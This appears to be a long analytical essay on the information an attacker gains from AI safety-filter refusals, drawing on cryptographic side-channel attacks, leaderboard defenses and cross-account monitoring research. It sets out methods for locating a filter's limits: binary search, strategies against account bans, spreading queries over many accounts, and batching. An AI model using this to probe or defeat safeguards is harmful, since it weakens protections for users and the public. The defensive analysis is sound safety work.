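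Unless the service delays its verdicts, a refused request therefore has to produce something the user can't distinguish from a real answer, so removing the word "refused" isn't enough. If the user can tell them apart even some of the time, each reply still reveals part of a bit. Suppose an attacker judges correctly, 80% of the time, whether the filter has replaced a reply. That is equivalent to a verdict with a 20% error rate, which carries 0.278 bits. Finding one of a million limits then takes at least about 72 queries instead of 20.

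An attacker who really learns nothing can still retry blindly, but each new input adds at most β to the chance of success.

### Stopping points, delays and wording

A filter can also disclose more than its operator intended if it checks a reply while the model is still writing it and cuts it off partway. Anthropic, for example, tells developers that a refusal can arrive before any output or after part of the reply. If a filter can stop a reply at any of 1,000 positions, the user can distinguish 1,001 outcomes, including a complete reply. That is almost 10 bits of information, about as much as a score with three decimal places.

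Replies carry less information on average when the filter lets most of them finish. If the filter stops half of the replies, at evenly spread positions, the average is up to 6 bits per reply. If it stops 1%, the average is up to 0.18 bits, a little over twice what the verdict alone would carry at that rate. Some of this information is about the reply rather than the filter, because the stopping position depends partly on where the model wrote the offending passage.

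Differences in delay and wording add to the number of refusals an attacker can tell apart. Suppose refusals come with four distinguishable delays and eight different messages, in any combination, at any of the 1,000 positions. That makes 32,000 kinds of refusal, or about 15 bits: 10 for the position, 2 for the delay and 3 for the message. But a difference carries information about the filter only if the filter's decision affects it. A message picked at random from a list of eight reveals nothing about the filter, even though the user can tell all eight apart. Anthropic warns developers that the text of its explanations isn't stable.

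Hiding one signal has no effect if another repeats it. A company might withhold the partial text of a stopped reply but charge for its length, so the attacker can still tell from the bill where the reply stopped. It might hide the category of a refusal but charge for refusals in only some categories, so the attacker could tell from the bill whether the refusal was in one of them.

The operator can reduce the number of stopping points by checking the reply at fixed intervals. Ten checkpoints leave 11 outcomes, or 3.5 bits. Holding back the whole reply until the check is finished leaves only two outcomes, but everyone waits longer for the first word.

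### A million answers of "valid" or "invalid"

Cryptographers learned in the 1990s how much harm a one-bit answer can do. With RSA encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt it. A widely used standard required each message to be put in a format that starts with the bytes 0 and 2 before encryption. Some servers returned an error when a decrypted message had the wrong format. Bleichenbacher (1998), in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1*, showed that these errors were enough for an attacker to decrypt an intercepted message.

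The attack works because RSA lets anyone multiply a hidden message by a chosen number without knowing the message. The attacker sends the server one multiple after another. When the server accepts one, the attacker knows its first two bytes, which places the multiple in a narrow range and rules out most of the possible messages. The attacker then chooses the next multiples based on the messages that are still possible.

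For a 1,024-bit key, Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack would take about 2^20 queries, or roughly a million. In tests with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, it took between 300,000 and 2 million.

The attacker uses nearly all of these queries to find the first three valid multiples. By a cautious estimate, only one random multiple in 364,000 has the right format, so each answer carries about 0.00005 bits, and the first 1.1 million answers carry about 60 bits in total. By then the attacker knows enough to choose multiples that are valid about one time in 11. Another 11,000 queries or so halve the remaining range about a thousand times, until only one message is left. With a slightly shorter key, of 1,017 bits, valid multiples are far more common from the start, so the whole attack takes only about 8,000 queries, even though the server's answers are just as short.

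The remedy was to give the same error for every kind of failure, but servers often got this wrong. Bleichenbacher reports that Hal Finney examined three servers. One checked only the format. Another also checked the message's length and version number but sent different alerts for different failures, so an attacker could still tell when the format was right. Only the third made all the checks and revealed nothing through its alerts.

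A server that returns identical error messages can still leak information through their timing. If it rejects a badly formatted message at once but checks a digital signature before rejecting a well-formatted one, its response time reveals whether the format was correct. Bleichenbacher recommended checking a message's integrity immediately after decrypting it, and preferred encryption schemes in which nobody can produce a valid encrypted message without already knowing its contents.

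With such a scheme, the server can keep reporting whether each message was valid. The attacker's altered messages almost always fail, so the answer is predictable and carries almost no information. A safety filter can't get the same protection, because an attacker can easily write inputs that it allows. Uniform errors also barely affect honest users of an encrypted connection, since their software hardly ever sends a malformed message, but a safety filter regularly refuses honest users, who want to know why.

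### When only the number of slow answers matters

Timing attacks also led to a bound under which even a million observations reveal very little. The time a server takes to decrypt a message can depend on its private key, so an attacker who measures enough response times may be able to work out the key. The defense combines blinding and bucketing. Blinding multiplies each message by a fresh random number before decryption and removes the effect afterwards, so the time no longer depends on the message the attacker chose. Bucketing holds each response until the next of a few fixed times, so if there are only two such times, the attacker sees only "fast" or "slow".

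Suppose the attacker makes n measurements. For any given key, each response is slow with the same probability, independently of the others, so the order of fast and slow responses says nothing about the key. Only the number of slow ones matters, and it can be anything from 0 to n. That makes n + 1 possible results, so n measurements leak at most

log₂(n + 1) bits.

If bucketing limits a system to b possible response times, n measurements leak at most (b − 1) · log₂(n + 1) bits, a bound that Doychev's doctoral thesis on timing attacks credits to Köpf and Dürmuth. With two buckets, a million measurements leak at most 20 bits, although a million independent yes-or-no answers could carry a million. With five buckets, the limit is 80 bits. Without bucketing, b can run into the thousands, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

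Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, proved tighter bounds, stated in terms of the attacker's chance of guessing the key in a single attempt. With two buckets, n measurements can multiply that chance by at most n + 1. If the chance starts at one in 2^128, a million measurements raise it to at most about one in 2^108.

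Even this overstates the leak, because the attacker can't reliably tell a key that gives 500,000 slow responses on average from one that gives 500,100. Issa and colleagues' measure of leakage gives a multiplier of about √(πn/2) for n measurements, which is about 1,250, or 10.3 bits, for a million measurements.

The same argument applies to an attacker who keeps sending one input to a filter that makes a fresh random choice each time. Every submission has the same chance of refusal, so only the number of refusals is informative. For ten submissions, that number has 11 possible values and gives at most 3.5 bits about the filter's rule. If the filter isn't random, all ten verdicts are the same and together give at most one bit.

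### Why choosing the inputs breaks the bound

The order of the verdicts does matter when the attacker changes the input between queries. Suppose the highest strength a filter allows is a whole number from 1 to 4. The attacker first sends strength 3, then strength 4 if the filter allowed it or strength 2 if the filter refused. "Allowed, refused" means the limit is 3, and "refused, allowed" means it is 2. Both transcripts contain one "allowed", so an attacker who knew only the count couldn't tell which of the two limits the filter has.

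*A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing* (Terauchi and Antonopoulos, 2019) gives a simple example of how far the protection can fail. A system holds an n-bit secret. The attacker names a bit position, and the system responds quickly if that bit is 0 and slowly if it is 1. Although there are only two response times, n queries reveal the entire secret. In another of the paper's examples, the response is slow whenever the secret plus the attacker's number exceeds a fixed total, so the attacker can find the secret by binary search. Blinding would prevent both attacks because the response time would no longer depend on what the attacker sent.

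Bucketing can still help when the attacker chooses the inputs, depending on what the buckets hide. Terauchi and Antonopoulos consider a login program that compares a guess with the password one bit at a time and stops at the first mismatch. Its running time shows how many leading bits are right, so an attacker can find a 64-bit password in 64 guesses. If response times are grouped into four buckets, the attacker must get a long run of bits right before the response time changes. By their formula, 32,000 guesses give at most about an even chance of finding the password.

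A filter that stops a reply at the first offending passage is a little like that login program, so fewer stopping points may slow an attacker down a great deal, though the amount depends on the filter's rule. Terauchi and Antonopoulos prove that bucketing protects an otherwise secure system if the system's response time doesn't depend on the attacker's input. A useful safety filter can't meet the equivalent condition, because its verdicts have to depend on the input.

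### Reporting only real improvements

If users need a score, the operator can limit how often it changes. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces such a method for machine learning competitions. Entrants submit predictions for a set of test questions, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The answers are secret, but every score reveals something about them, so an entrant who submits often enough can fit the predictions to those questions and get a high score with a poor model.

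The Ladder mechanism keeps the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a fixed margin η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the old score, and the entrant can't tell whether the submission was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

Blum and Hardt prove that this works by counting transcripts. If errors are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the best score can improve by η only about 1/η times. Someone who knew when each improvement happened, and what the new score was, could reconstruct everything the entrant saw. After t submissions, that takes at most

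(1/η + 2) · log₂(4t/η) bits.

With η = 0.1, the Ladder limits the total information revealed to at most 183 bits over a thousand submissions and 303 bits over a million. If the leaderboard instead showed every score rounded to one decimal place, a thousand submissions could reveal up to about 3,460 bits and a million up to about 3.5 million, because rounding only limits the information in each answer.

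To test this, Blum and Hardt submitted random guesses to a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. They kept the guesses that scored above 50% and combined them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard, the combined guess scored much better than chance, but it was right only about half the time on 8,000 other questions. They prove that the attack still works if the leaderboard rounds scores to the nearest 1.6 percentage points. Against the Ladder, they kept only the guesses that improved the displayed score. Each improvement made the next one less likely, so they kept few guesses and the combined guess gained little.

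The Ladder did almost no harm to honest entrants. Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 usable submissions from a real competition, using a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically. Only a few of the top ten places changed, and the differences were not statistically significant.

A filter that displays a risk score could use the same rule. With η = 0.1, an attacker lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.5 would see the display change at most four times, and would have to find each improvement of that size without seeing whether smaller changes helped. The rule offers less protection to a filter that gives only a verdict, because a competition organizer can safely announce a real improvement, whereas the first "allowed" verdict on a harmful input is what the attacker wants.

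The bound also assumes one display per person. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant controls. If the number of questions is fixed, the error bound therefore grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so 1,000 accounts make it ten times as large.

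### Weaker answers in place of refusals

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to withhold even the refusal signal for one kind of request. Fortune (2026) reported that the system card for Claude Fable 5, a 319-page document of safety disclosures, described the measure. When users asked for help with some advanced AI development, the service would give them a less capable model without telling them.

Many AI researchers objected. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, some complained that the measure would hinder benchmarking and AI research in the public interest, and others complained that it made any Anthropic release hard to trust. One critic, Lambert, called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned". Within days, Anthropic announced that it would openly switch such users to an older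 model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a notice now appears at every such switch and a label shows which model wrote the reply. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Developers who use the switching feature get the name of the model that answered and the category of the refusal, if there is one. A disclosed switch therefore reveals as much as an open refusal, but someone with a harmless request usually still gets a useful answer.

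Many of the people affected have harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are likely benign, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

OpenAI has also switched models without notice. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT was testing a router that sent emotional or sensitive messages to a stricter model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that users could learn of the switch by asking the model. Anyone who knew to ask could therefore still get the bit, and an attacker was more likely to ask than an ordinary user. OpenAI has since described visible messages for requests about cybersecurity or biology. One says that a request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time, and offers a faster but possibly less capable model. Another says only that the content can't be shown. Together with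 a normal reply, these make three distinguishable answers, or at most 1.6 bits.

Substituted answers also make models harder to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting Fable 5 or a weaker model under the same name. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so testers learned little about the model they wanted to measure.

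A secret switch most harms users who were refused by mistake. An attacker can compare replies until they notice the difference, but an ordinary user has no reason to, and will probably assume the weaker answer is the model's best. Even a suspicious user might not find the cause, because Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

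A user who knows about the block can edit the message, report a mistake or, for defensive cybersecurity work, apply to a verification program for access on the Opus models. Anthropic says reports of wrongly blocked requests help it make its safeguards more precise. A company that hid its refusals would receive far fewer of those reports, so it would find it harder to discover its mistakes.

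## Rate limits, account bans and monitoring across accounts

Rate limits and closing accounts with too many refusals reduce the number of verdicts an attacker gets, while random refusals and vaguer answers reduce what the attacker learns from each verdict.

### A thousand queries a day

If a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day, a 20-query binary search takes minutes. Even if the service spaced those queries evenly over the day, the search would take only about half an hour. To make it last a month, the service would have to allow less than one query a day, and it would lose its ordinary users.

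The same cap is a serious obstacle to attacks that need many queries.

| Attack | Queries | Days with one account | Days with 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a million limits, reliable verdicts | 20 | under 1 | under 1 |
| One of a million limits, 45% of verdicts wrong | at least 2,760 | 3 | under 1 |
| Blind retries, 1 in 10,000 succeeds | 23,000 | 23 | under 1 |
| Lowd and Meek's spam filter, median | 261,000 | 261 | 3 |
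| Blind retries, 1 in a million succeeds | 2.3 million | 2,300 | 23 |

The figures for blind retries are for a 90% chance of success. An attacker with 100 accounts can combine the verdicts from all of them, so the per-account cap slows the attack only if accounts are hard to get.

### Why retraining makes old verdicts less useful

A slow search gives the operator time to change the filter. If the operator updates the spam filter every week, a 261-day attack spans 37 updates, and each one can make earlier verdicts wrong.

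Suppose each update reverses a random 10% of the filter's verdicts. A verdict collected just before the latest update then has a 10% chance of being wrong, and carries at most 0.531 bits about the current filter, compared with at most 1 bit for a fresh verdict. After two updates it carries at most 0.320 bits, after five 0.079 and after ten 0.008. If the operator updates the filter daily and the attacker collects 1,000 verdicts a day, the whole collection never carries more than about 2,400 bits about the current filter, so an attack that needs 10,000 bits would never finish.

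If an update moves a filter's hidden limit, an attacker can repeat the search because it is short. If the limit moves by up to 1,000 strengths in either direction, an attacker who knew the old limit can find the new one with 11 queries. If the new limit could be anywhere on the scale, the search takes 20.

Small updates to a real filter mostly change verdicts on inputs near its boundary, where an attacker's search ends up, rather than at random. An input that passed by a wide margin may keep passing for many updates. Operators also fix the weaknesses they discover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that the company used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards. Such a fix stops an attacker from reusing an input every day, but it comes too late if the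 attacker needed only one harmful answer and already has it.

### A ban as an egg-drop puzzle

If a service closes an account at the kth refusal, an attacker faces a version of a well-known puzzle. A player has k identical eggs and must find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall, using as few drops as possible. The player can reuse an egg until it breaks. Each strength the attacker tries corresponds to a floor, and each refusal to a broken egg. The attacker must have enough information to work out the limit by the kth refusal, when the account closes.

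Counting transcripts again gives the minimum number of queries. A transcript of N verdicts depends only on which of them are refusals, and there are C(N,i) ways to place i refusals. If at most k are possible, N queries can separate at most

C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,k)

limits. This is the same sum as in Berlekamp's bound, where it counted the ways to place up to k lies.

An attacker can always reach this number. After the first query, N − 1 queries remain, along with k − 1 refusals if it was refused or all k if it was allowed. The attacker can choose the query's strength so that neither outcome leaves more possible limits than the remaining queries and refusals can separate, because the numbers of limits separable after each outcome add up to the sum above.

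An attacker whose only account closes at the first refusal needs up to 999,999 queries to find the filter's limit among a million possibilities. The attacker can't skip a strength, because a refusal would then leave several limits possible and no account to test them with.

With two refusals, 1,414 queries are enough. The attacker first sends strength 1,415. If the filter refuses it, the attacker goes back to strength 2 and climbs one step at a time, which takes at most 1,413 more queries. If the filter allows it, the attacker jumps to 2,828. Each later jump is one step shorter than the last because one fewer query remains for the step-by-step climb. Three refusals reduce the number to 182 queries, and five reduce it to 43.

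These counts apply to finding the filter's exact limit. An attacker who needs only a certain strength, like the advertiser who needed four advertising words, can check with one query whether the filter allows it, so a ban hardly matters.

A ban is much more effective when inputs have no order and the attacker has to guess. Every failed guess is then a refusal, so an attacker who makes 23,000 guesses and is banned at the fifth refusal on each account needs up to 4,600 accounts. The 1,000-query daily cap would delay the same attack by only 23 days.

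### What a ban costs ordinary users

An operator can't set k very low, because filters also refuse harmless requests. At the 0.05% refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an average user would reach a fifth refusal after 10,000 requests. People who work in biology or computer security would probably reach it much sooner. If refusals never expired, the service would eventually ban most of its long-term customers.

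If the service instead counts only recent refusals, a patient attacker needs only one account. For example, if five refusals in a calendar month lead to a ban, an attacker who stops at four each month can finish a 20-query search in at most five months.

A rule based on the share of refusals is fairer to heavy users. Suppose the service closes any account that has had more than 5% of its queries refused by the time of a review. An attacker can then get four refusals in 80 queries without losing the account. Four refusals are enough to identify the filter's limit among a million possibilities in 71 queries, and the attacker can send nine harmless queries to keep the share at 5%. This rule therefore raises the number of queries the attacker needs from 20 to 80.

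### Four accounts undo the ban

The attacker can also continue the same search on a new account when the service closes the current one. If each account allows five refusals, four accounts allow 20. A 20-query search can't produce more than that, so the attacker can run an ordinary binary search as if there were no ban. Two accounts are almost as good, since their ten refusals are enough for a 21-query search.

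| Account closes at | One account | Two accounts | Four accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st refusal | 999,999 | 1,414 | 71 |
| 2nd refusal | 1,414 | 71 | 24 |
| 3rd refusal | 182 | 32 | 21 |
| 5th refusal | 43 | 21 | 20 |

The table shows how many queries the attacker needs when there are a million possible limits. A second account helps the attacker most when the rule is strictest. A ban at the first refusal looks almost unbeatable when the attacker has one account, but with four accounts it makes the search only about three and a half times as long.

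Attackers have used far more than four accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, not searching for gaps in a filter, but the campaigns show how many accounts a well-funded attacker can get. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges over the whole campaign, fewer than a cap of 1,000 a day would allow in a single day. With that many accounts under the same cap, the 261,000 queries for the spam filter would use about 1% of the accounts' combined daily allowance.

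Anthropic had new defenses against such campaigns by October 2026, and early evidence in its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that they cut the data the campaigns collected by around 90% to 99%. If an attacker's supply of verdicts fell by as much, an attack would take 10 to 100 times as long. That delay would seriously hinder an attacker who needs 261,000 verdicts but would hardly matter if the attacker needed only 20.

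### Bans, identity checks and resold access

Anthropic (2025) reported that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and that about 1,000 of 35,000 appeals succeeded. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 as 11.4 million bans and 42,000 successful appeals out of 398,000. By these figures, the number of bans grew more than 16-fold in a year, and the success rate of appeals rose from 3% to 11%.

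Neither success rate shows how many bans were mistaken. Only 3% to 5% of bans led to an appeal, and someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to file one. The totals also don't show how many verdicts an attacker gets before losing an account. Anthropic lists warnings, suspensions and terminations as possible penalties, but doesn't say how many violations lead to each.

Some rule-breakers use the service a lot. Anthropic estimated in a stock-market filing that customers whose use broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The company warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

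An operator can make each new account harder to open by asking for proof of identity. In April 2026 Anthropic was introducing identity checks for "a few use cases", according to the copy of its help page in *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. If every account required a different person's documents, many attackers could still open four accounts, but opening 4,600 would be a major undertaking.

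Resellers of API access undermine such checks because the buyer never opens an account with the company. An API is the connection through which programs send requests to a model. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The post attributed attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

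The agency was writing about attacks on organizations, not on safety filters, but resale affects rate limits and bans. A reseller can spread one buyer's queries over many accounts and mix them with other buyers' harmless requests, which lowers each account's share of refusals. When the company closes an account, the reseller can move the buyer to another. An attacker with a capable open model may not need to get past a company's filter.

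### When verdicts arrive late

An operator could allow unlimited queries but delay the verdicts, for example until the end of the day. An attacker would then have to choose a whole batch of queries before seeing any of the verdicts.

On a single scale, a batch of m strengths divides the possible limits into m + 1 stretches, and the verdicts show which stretch contains the true one. The next batch divides that stretch in the same way. After r rounds the attacker can separate (m + 1)^r limits, so finding one of n takes

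(m + 1)^r ≥ n.

| Rounds | Queries per round | Queries in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

If verdicts arrive once a day, an attacker who sends one query at a time needs 20 days to find which of a million possible limits the filter uses. With a cap of 1,000 queries a day, the attacker can finish in two days by sending 999 on each. A cap of 100 extends the search to three days, and a cap of nine extends it to six. A delay is therefore effective only with a very low cap.

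Delayed verdicts and account bans can undermine each other. In the two-day search, the filter refuses about half of each batch on average, or about 1,000 queries in all. If the service closes each account at its fifth refusal, the attacker needs about 200 accounts, but each closure reveals that the filter has refused five of that account's queries, so the delay no longer fully hides the verdicts. If the service waits until the end of the day to close accounts, the attacker can send a whole batch from one account and needs only two accounts.

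Services that can tolerate delays are also hard to find. An email provider can keep a sender waiting to learn whether a message arrived, but a chatbot's users expect an answer within seconds, and delaying the verdict would delay the answer.

### How much adaptivity is worth

Late verdicts hurt an attacker searching a scale only because each query is a comparison. Zhou and Hero (2020), in *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem*, studied a questioner who can choose any set and ask whether a hidden point lies in it. They measured the benefit of choosing each question based on earlier answers by how much more precisely the same number of questions can locate the point.

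Under their formulas, a questioner who gets noiseless answers learns about one bit per question, even when all the questions are fixed in advance. To identify one of a million candidates, the questioner can ask about all 20 binary digits of its number at once. Knowing the first digit wouldn't change the second question, so delayed answers don't increase the number of questions needed. Similarly, an attacker who wants to learn a filter's whole list of 1,000 unrelated phrases can send all 1,000 queries in one batch.

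Noise makes adaptivity valuable even for arbitrary questions. If the error rate doesn't depend on the question, and the questioner accepts a probability ε of missing the target, n fixed questions give about

nC + √(nV) · Φ⁻¹(ε)

bits. C is the channel capacity, and V measures how much the information from one answer varies. Φ⁻¹(ε) is the point below which a share ε of a standard bell curve lies, so it is negative for small ε. The second term is a safety margin, because a questioner who can't add questions later has to allow for an unlucky run of errors.

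An adaptive questioner who asks an average of n questions gets about nC/(1 − ε) bits, where C is the channel capacity in bits per answer and ε is the allowed probability of identifying the wrong candidate. If 10% of answers are wrong and ε = 0.01, identifying one of a million candidates takes about 73 fixed questions or an average of 37 adaptive ones, leaving out smaller terms in both formulas.

The adaptive method behind this formula picks the set for each question at random and uses the answers only to decide when to stop. In Zhou and Hero (2021), *Achievable Resolution Limits for the Noisy Adaptive 20 Questions Problem*, the questioner updates a score for every candidate after each answer and stops as soon as any score passes a threshold. The questioner also gives up at the start with probability ε, but at ε = 0.01 that saves only about 1% of the questions. Nearly all of the saving comes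 from stopping early when the answers happen to be clear.

Withholding noisy verdicts would roughly double the work for an attacker who could ask any question, but it would add far more work for an attacker limited to comparisons.

### Looking for one attacker behind many accounts

Rate limits and bans count queries and refusals per account, so both become much stronger if the operator can recognize the same attacker across accounts. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (ICML 2026) reports that an automated attack using only a one-bit verdict per query got past the strongest deployed classifiers but drew relatively many flags. It recommends monitoring queries in batches as well as individually.

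Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026). It targets attackers who split a harmful computing task among many accounts so that each conversation looks harmless. Anthropic discovered a real campaign of this sort, against about thirty targets, by connecting evidence from separate sessions. In the paper's tests, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught split attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

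The new monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. A second model turns the request and its conversation into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. The system adds the request to the most similar group of earlier requests, whichever accounts they came from, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
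4. If the request is suspicious in itself, or if its group has built up enough suspicion across sessions, a language model reads the group's most suspicious entries together and decides whether to refuse the request.

The third step keeps the system fast by letting the monitor compare each request with only a summary of each group. Comparing it with every earlier conversation would take too long on a large service. The fourth step is slow but rarely runs, and the added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests.

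The second condition in the fourth step makes the system useful against pooled accounts. Several moderately suspicious requests can trigger a review even if none would alone, and opening a new account doesn't reset the total.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Brown and colleagues hid 50 split attacks in records of harmless coding and web-browsing conversations, and repeated the test five times with different harmless records. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. Both monitors used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini.

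| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time, stricter | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts, stricter | 85.0% | 4.30% |

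At the stricter setting, the new monitor roughly halved the false alarms for the same detection rate. It also caught attacks sooner, after the attacker had completed 25.4 harmful steps by the paper's measure, compared with 37.2 under an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks.

The false-alarm rates are still high for a public service. In a test with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless conversations, and 4.30% means about 1,170. At the lower rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse 14,700. The lower rate is about 29 times the share of traffic refused by the filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, though the comparison is rough because the two systems detect different things. The test policy was also deliberately strict and forbade hacking exercises, which many services would allow.

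### Repeated attempts leave a trail

Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. Unlike real attackers, these testers could see its scores and groupings. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. The monitor caught 82% of the sessions that used one type of attack (528 of 644) and all 29 that used another.

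The exercise showed that related requests could end up in separate groups, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous examples stayed in the monitor's memory too long, which caused false alarms. The team changed the design to reduce both problems.

The monitor was built for split tasks, but it unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreak attempts too, because people reused variants of the same attack under different names. It flagged harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions. Additional activity within a single conversation also helped at first, but the effect soon leveled off.

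This is encouraging for an operator who wants to stop searches for a gap in a filter, because such searches consist largely of variants. Suppose each refused query has a 20% chance of being recognized as part of the same search, independently of the others. An average 20-query binary search produces ten refusals, so it has an 11% chance of escaping notice. For a search with 100 refusals, the chance is about one in five billion. But if an attacker's first attempt works, there are no refusals to connect.

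The service also has to act on a detection before the search ends. If it refuses every related request once it recognizes the search, those refusals give the attacker no further information about the filter. Closing the accounts a day later is too late to stop a 20-query search.

Brown and colleagues write that their monitor doesn't solve the problem, since a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. Its advantage also shrinks as harmless traffic grows. They tested at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the ratio could be far higher on a large public service. All the traffic was simulated and all the attacks concerned computer security, so the detection rates may not carry over to other subjects. But a model newer than GPT-4.1 mini, which dates from April 2025, might judge the groups more accurately.
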